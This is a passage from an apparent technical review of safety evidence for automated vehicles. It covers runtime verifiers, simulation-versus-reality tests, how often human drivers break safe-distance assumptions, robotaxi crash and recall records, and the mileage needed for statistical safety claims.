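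Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested a similar idea on one-tenth-scale racing cars, in simulation and on hardware. Their software predicts the area the car could reach under its current command and switches to a simpler collision-avoiding controller if that area touches an obstacle. The guarantee depends on an opponent keeping its speed and direction during the short prediction time, so it does not cover sudden braking.

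A check like this also has to finish on time on the kind of processor found in a car. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) ran a trajectory checker on an automotive real-time chip and on a desktop computer. The chip took 1.10 ms per trajectory on average and at most 1.20 ms. The desktop averaged 0.17 ms but once took 1.53 ms. The chip is the better choice for a safety function, even though it is slower on average, because its worst-case time is shorter and more predictable.

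So far, the checker tests only whether the car could physically follow a trajectory and how plausible the trajectory is. It does not yet check for obstacles, which would take additional time. Moller and colleagues fed it recorded trajectories, with no sensors or car connected, and planned to test it next with hardware in the loop and on a vehicle.

### When sensor error is part of the test

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulated and real driving. They found that simulators can mislead by making driving easier than it is on the road, which hides real failures and creates false confidence, or by introducing artefacts that cause failures that never happen on the road. Of the 235 studies, 76 used a full-size vehicle, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only seven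 dealt with the car's estimate of its own position.

Both kinds of misleading result appear in one experiment by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small model car with a real camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks with obstacles. One driving system was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles, planning and control. The other was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. They tested each system in four ways:

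- entirely in simulation
- with the real car driving on simulated sensor data
- with the real car and real sensor data, into which software inserted virtual objects (mixed reality)
- with the real car and real obstacles

The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
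|---|---|---|---|---|
| modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| neural network, same course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The modular system failed in four of its eight real runs, but this failure never appeared in simulation. The neural network, which had learned from real images, failed in simulation but not on the same course in reality, and the simulation did not predict its real failures in the unfamiliar room. The number of runs is small. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, four failures would still all fall among the real runs about 4% of the time.

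To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The real car then completed all eight runs without a failure. The average Fréchet distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This measure resembles the Skorokhod distance but does not count time shifts.

Nobody had proved anything about this planner, but its success depended on a correct state estimate, as the guarantees in the earlier sections do.

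In the BMW experiments, Pek and Althoff could also have used mixed reality to draw the cutting-in car into the camera and lidar data. The perception software would then have had to detect the car among real noise, still without risking a collision. In the small-car study, mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real tests on every course. Full-size cars at road speeds would need separate tests, because the small car's depth sensor reached only 5 m and the obstacles stood still.

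Even the fully real runs left out errors in estimating the car's own position. Four motion-capture cameras in the room tracked the car to within a millimetre, and the modular system took the car's position from their readings. On a road, it would have to estimate that position itself.

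## Evidence from recorded traffic and public roads

On the test tracks, researchers chose what the other road users did, and software often supplied their positions. Neither is true on public roads, where the car has to detect other road users itself. Researchers have run verifiers on recorded drives and used recordings of ordinary traffic to measure how often drivers break the assumptions behind a proof. Crash counts and recall reports from driverless taxis provide further evidence.

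### Checking a human driver's commute

Pek and Althoff recorded a BMW 7 Series in commuter traffic on the afternoon of 13 March 2019. A person drove the 17 km between two BMW sites in Unterschleißheim and Munich four times, taking about 23 minutes each time. The route included city streets with a 30 km/h limit and country roads with a 100 km/h limit.

Afterwards, they ran their verification software on the recordings. At each step, it treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended plan and looked for a fail-safe trajectory. They report results from the drive with the most interventions, in which the software made 6,157 checks, four or five a second. Of these, 6,056 (98.36%) passed. In the other 101, the software would have started an emergency manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff examined each of these by hand.

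| Cause of the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| high uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | yes |
| right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | no |
| solver found no trajectory although the situation was safe | 14 | no |
| vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | no |

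By this count, 47 interventions were justified and 54 were not. The missing right-of-way rules are the easiest problem to fix. For example, the software predicted that an oncoming car would turn left into the BMW's path while the BMW was turning right. Adding the right-of-way rule would remove this false alarm, but the proof would then also depend on oncoming drivers giving way.

The 18 uncertain cases, 0.3% of all checks, are the study's only direct measure of sensing problems. "Justified" here means that a verifier has to allow for the uncertainty, whether or not anyone was in danger. A passenger might therefore have found up to 72 of the 101 interventions unnecessary.

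The percentages cannot be turned into a reliable rate, because checks a quarter of a second apart cover almost the same scene. All seven map failures came from one vehicle that drove into a parking area. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds, or about eight checks. If every intervention had lasted that long, the 101 failed checks would amount to about 13 interventions, or about one every two minutes. If each had lasted a single check, there would have been more than four a minute.

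Even so, the study suggests that worst-case prediction need not make a car too cautious, since the software accepted nearly everything an ordinary driver did in dense traffic. Pek and Althoff estimate that the longest unjustified intervention would have slowed the car by 30% before it recovered.

However, the software never controlled the car. Once the software had braked, the BMW and the traffic behind it would have been in different places than in the recording, so the later checks do not show how the drive would have continued.

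The study also cannot identify objects that the sensors missed. The software checked each plan against road users detected by the car's own sensors, so a plan could have passed and counted towards the 98.36% even if the sensors had missed a cyclist. Finding such cases would take an independent record of who was on the road, for example from a drone.

### A planner that ignored other traffic

In their 2020 study of legal safety, Pek and colleagues tested the verifier on critical urban scenes they had recorded in real traffic. One planner they paired with it did not account for other road users. The simulated car still executed only safe trajectories, because the verifier rejected the dangerous plans and supplied fallbacks.

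Only the planner was blind, though, because the verifier took the positions of other road users from the recordings.

Another weakness of replays is that the recorded road users usually follow their original paths whatever the simulated car does. If the car brakes early, for example, the driver behind does not react.

### How often drivers break the assumptions

Under both legal safety and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and may rely on the driver behind to do the same. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, measured how often drivers do so. They used video recordings of 8,543 vehicles on a boulevard and a motorway in the United States, made during two morning rush hours in June 2005. Their safe distance is

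v_f δ + (v_f² − v_p²)/(2a),

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_p the speed of the car in front, δ the reaction time and a the braking strength, set to 8 m/s² for both cars. They computed it for a human who needs two seconds to brake fully and for a machine that needs 0.3 seconds.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) makes a similar check with rules in linear temporal logic and a reaction time of one second. It uses recordings of one merging area in Germany and one in China.

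In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues analysed a much larger set, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds about 574 hours of driving from six US cities. They sampled it once a second and checked the driving against speed limits and the American rule of thumb that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car ahead.

| Recording | Rule | Share that broke it |
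|---|---|---|
| US boulevard, 2,442 vehicles | safe distance, human reaction | 51.6% of readings |
| US boulevard, 2,442 vehicles | safe distance, machine reaction | 3.3% of readings |
| US motorway, 6,101 vehicles | safe distance, human reaction | 61.0% of readings |
| US motorway, 6,101 vehicles | safe distance, machine reaction | 1.1% of readings |
| German merging area | safe distance, one-second reaction | about 8% of the time |
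| Chinese merging area | safe distance, one-second reaction | about 4% of the time |
| Six US cities, 14.3 million data points | three-second gap | just under half of drivers |
| Six US cities, 4.4 million data points | speed limit | under 40% |

These rates depend at least as much on the chosen formula as on the drivers. Althoff and Lösch conclude that a car with fast reactions could drive almost exactly as people do and still be safe, but they assume that it and the car ahead brake equally hard. Under that assumption, the fast-reacting car needs a gap of only 9 m when both travel at 30 m/s. The required gap rises to 83 m with the braking limits from the earlier RSS example, where the ego vehicle may brake only half as hard as the car ahead. By that standard, far more than 1% of motorway readings would probably have been unsafe.

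They also assume that the automated car tracks every surrounding vehicle and that perception adds no delay. If perception added half a second of delay, the 9 m gap would grow to 24 m.

Lane changes break the assumptions more often than steady following. In the German and Chinese recordings, about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. In the American recordings, the new gap behind a merging vehicle was unsafe for a human follower in 48% of cases on the boulevard and 79% on the motorway, compared with 11% and 14% for an automated follower. An automated car cannot prevent these cut-ins, so its proof has to cover what it does when it starts from an unsafe gap. RSS therefore prescribes a response to dangerous situations as well as a safe distance.

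Speeding also matters to worst-case prediction, which assumes a limit on how far another vehicle can travel. Bogdoll and colleagues score drivers by dividing the speed limit by their speed. They found almost no scores below 0.75 and concluded that drivers usually stay within 25% of the limit, but a score of 0.75 means driving a third faster than the limit. Pek and Althoff's predictions allow for speeds up to 20% above the limit, a score of 0.83, so some drivers who seem only slightly fast in this dataset may have been outside the predicted area.

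The dataset also contains errors. Bogdoll and colleagues found that the lowest scores for following distance came mostly from overlapping vehicle detections. An engineer who set a limit from those scores would be treating sensor errors as reckless driving.

The assumption about hard braking has the greatest effect on RSS distances. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which explains RSS, argues that people do not expect the car ahead to brake like a race car, so an automated car need not expect it either. Choosing a number is difficult. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) found the largest values for the scenarios in the IEEE 2846 standard in almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable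 road users.

In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was 2.0 m/s². Cars on a dry road can brake at 8 m/s² or more, so the recording evidently contains no emergency stop. If an engineer used 2.0 m/s² as the hardest expected braking in the RSS formula and kept the other values from the earlier example, the formula would require no gap at 50 km/h. With 8 m/s², it requires 25 m. The RSS proof also depends on the car ahead being able to brake harder than the ego vehicle, and a value of 2.0 m/s² would break that condition.

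The data include hardly any examples of some groups. For instance, only three pedestrians walked along the road ahead of a car, and Certad and colleagues warn that the limit for this group may not be representative.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses 63 hours of driving to derive a limit from how often traffic may exceed it. For vehicles that cut in, the limit applies to the other vehicle's speed as a fraction of the ego vehicle's. It is 0.81 if traffic may go below it once in ten hours, and 0.42 if only once in 100 hours. With the lower limit, an ego vehicle at 30 m/s must handle cut-ins as slow as 13 m/s rather than 24 m/s, and needs about nine times as much room to brake to the other vehicle's speed.

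A limit that traffic breaks once in 100 hours cannot be measured directly from 63 hours of data, so it is estimated from a curve fitted to the most extreme tenth of the observations. A target like one death in 10⁹ hours lies much further out on such a curve, where the recording has no data to confirm the curve's shape.

### Which assumptions failed in deployed cars

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. According to Automotive Fleet, the software also did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, and it failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre.

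The car covered about 100 m in 5.6 seconds and could have stopped within about 25 m, so the failure was in classification and prediction. Checking plans against every permitted movement would not automatically have prevented it, because that method also sets different limits on how pedestrians and vehicles can move. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a car, it predicts that she will stay in the lane.

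In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 6 m. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible emergency manoeuvre after a side impact, and a proof could easily treat it as the safe end of a drive, but here the state estimate did not include the person under the car.

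Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has filed several recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Most such recalls are software updates.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | one hit a utility pole in an alley | classification and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | hit gates, chains and similar barriers | detection or classification |
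| December 2025 | over 3,000 | drove on past stopped school buses | rule |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | slowed, then drove into standing water | classification |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | entered closed freeway construction zones | map and detection |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes | map and detection |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | moved off while a police officer was out of view | hidden area |

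In the 2024 case, Waymo's software underestimated how serious hitting the wooden pole would be because it had given the pole a low damage score. The map also lacked the hard edge of the road. The 2025 recall applied to software released before 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

The flood recall followed an event on 20 April 2026, when, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that cars could detect standing water and slow down, yet fail to stop. The software misjudged whether the road was passable. As a first remedy, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its restrictions for bad weather. This is the same idea as narrowing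 the conditions of a perception contract until the proof holds.

The closed lanes are a real example of the cones in the section on uncertain maps. The June recall covered 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, but the problem returned. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives details from the November filing. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a marked construction zone on 9 November.

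Nobody was hurt in these 11 cases. The Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and that the company then stopped driving on freeways across the United States. The route-repair theorem of Guo and colleagues requires a robot to learn that a cell is blocked before entering it, whereas these cars entered closed freeway lanes and could continue at speed.

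In May, a Waymo car correctly recognised a police officer's signal to stop at a junction and stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The software had not kept the instruction in force while the officer was hidden. It treated "no stop signal visible" as "no stop signal", the same error as treating unobserved road as empty. Assuming phantom vehicles at the edge of the visible area could have kept the car waiting even without the remembered signal.

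The school-bus recall concerns the rule itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights were off or the stop arm was back in. The requirement is an "until" formula like the one for pedestrians in the first section:

G(bus signalling → (car stopped U signal over)).

A controller synthesised from this formula could not drive on early as long as the car read the lights correctly. Formal synthesis addresses this failure more directly than any other in the table.

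NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo had reported its software update complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions a similar NHTSA investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology, which followed 58 incident reports.

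NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Waymo says its car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which removes almost 90% of the car's kinetic energy.

The phantom-pedestrian calculation from the earlier section shows that such a case tests the assumption about how fast pedestrians move. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² is safe if a hidden pedestrian needs at least 0.78 seconds to reach its path. In that time, a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s covers 1.6 m, while a child running at 4 m/s covers 3.1 m. A car that allows only for walking pace can therefore obey its proved speed limit and still hit a running child.

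### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Individual incidents do not show how often such incidents happen. Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars and compares them with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
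| any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the first row, the percentages correspond to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A difference that large is not due to chance, but how much of it is due to the software depends on the benchmark, which Waymo's researchers built from police reports. They weighted the benchmark towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised the figure for injury crashes because people do not report about 32% of them. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit every city.

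The benchmark excludes freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, all at Waymo, have since calculated separate human crash rates for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025).

These figures are good evidence that the fleet is safer than average drivers on city streets. They don't confirm or refute a proof, because a proof covers only what happens when its assumptions hold, while a crash rate also depends on how often the assumptions fail and what happens then. For example, a car could have a valid proof that it won't cause collisions as long as its sensing error stays within a bound. If the bound fails once every 1,000 miles and one failure in 500 ends in an injury crash, the car would have two injury crashes per million miles, three times Waymo's rate, even though the proof is still valid. A car with better sensors and no proof could have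 fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's figures also include crashes regardless of who was at fault, whereas legal safety excludes those that others cause by breaking the rules. The difference shows in the types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, but 88 front-to-rear crashes compared with 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes include those in which another driver hits the back of the Waymo car, which a legally safe car need not prevent.

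An automated car with a good average safety record can also show a pattern of driving that people would not accept. Koopman and Widen argue that such a car should meet conditions beyond lower overall risk. For instance, it should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human. Passing a school bus while children cross could violate these conditions even if nobody is hurt.

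### How many miles a statistical case needs

Fatal accidents are so rare that using them to compare safety requires very long test distances. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Showing at the 5% significance level that an automated car does better would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres.

Over 6.62 billion km, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average, and a car half as dangerous would have five. A car only as safe as a human driver would also have five or fewer about 7% of the time by chance, so five accidents are only just enough to tell the two apart. If the car has no fatal accidents, about 2 billion km is enough, which is three times the average distance between fatal accidents for human drivers.

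Where the death rate is higher, fewer miles are needed to show that a car is safer. Arizona had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, according to APM Research Lab. If each death is treated as a separate accident, the same reasoning implies that it would take 173 million miles without a death to show a rate below Arizona's, or about 580 million miles if the car is half as dangerous. Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed the first distance but are less than half the second. The comparison is rough because the Arizona rate covers every kind of road.

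Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a goal of one death in 10⁹ hours and calculated that demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles of driving, about 110 times what Waymo's fleet has driven. Each software update also weakens the evidence from accumulated miles, since miles driven with an old version are direct evidence only about that version.

A proof can reduce the amount of test driving needed, because engineers can test its assumptions one at a time, and many of them fail more often than cars crash. If a proof requires the gap estimate to be within 2 m of the truth, 300 hours of driving without a larger error show, with 95% confidence, that such errors happen less than once per 100 hours. If one in a thousand of these errors led to a death, the upper limit on the death rate would be one per 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too high. To reach the goal, engineers would also need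 evidence that at most one such error in ten million is fatal.

### What companies publish about formal methods

Mobileye makes the strongest public claim, describing RSS as an open and "verifiable mathematical model" for the safety of automated vehicles. That description fits the rules for distance and right of way, whose consequences others have checked with theorem provers. But for sensing, Mobileye relies on redundancy and statistics.

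Waymo evaluates whether its software is ready for the road through a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence. It calls the crash rates a retrospective validation of that judgement. A proof about one component could be part of such a case, along with tests and driving data.

UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated vehicles, uses a driver model to decide whether an automated car could have prevented a crash. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* compares this model with RSS and with recorded drivers on German motorways. In some cases, the regulation's model does not account for a careful driver's ability to avoid a crash by slowing down early and gently. A car could therefore meet the regulation's standard in a situation where a defensive human would have done better.

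Pek and Althoff write that authorities must pass rules on the safety of autonomous vehicles before manufacturers can certify online verification in production cars. If the legal definition of safe driving changes, the software would use the new limits to predict what other road users may do, and the rest of the method would stay the same.
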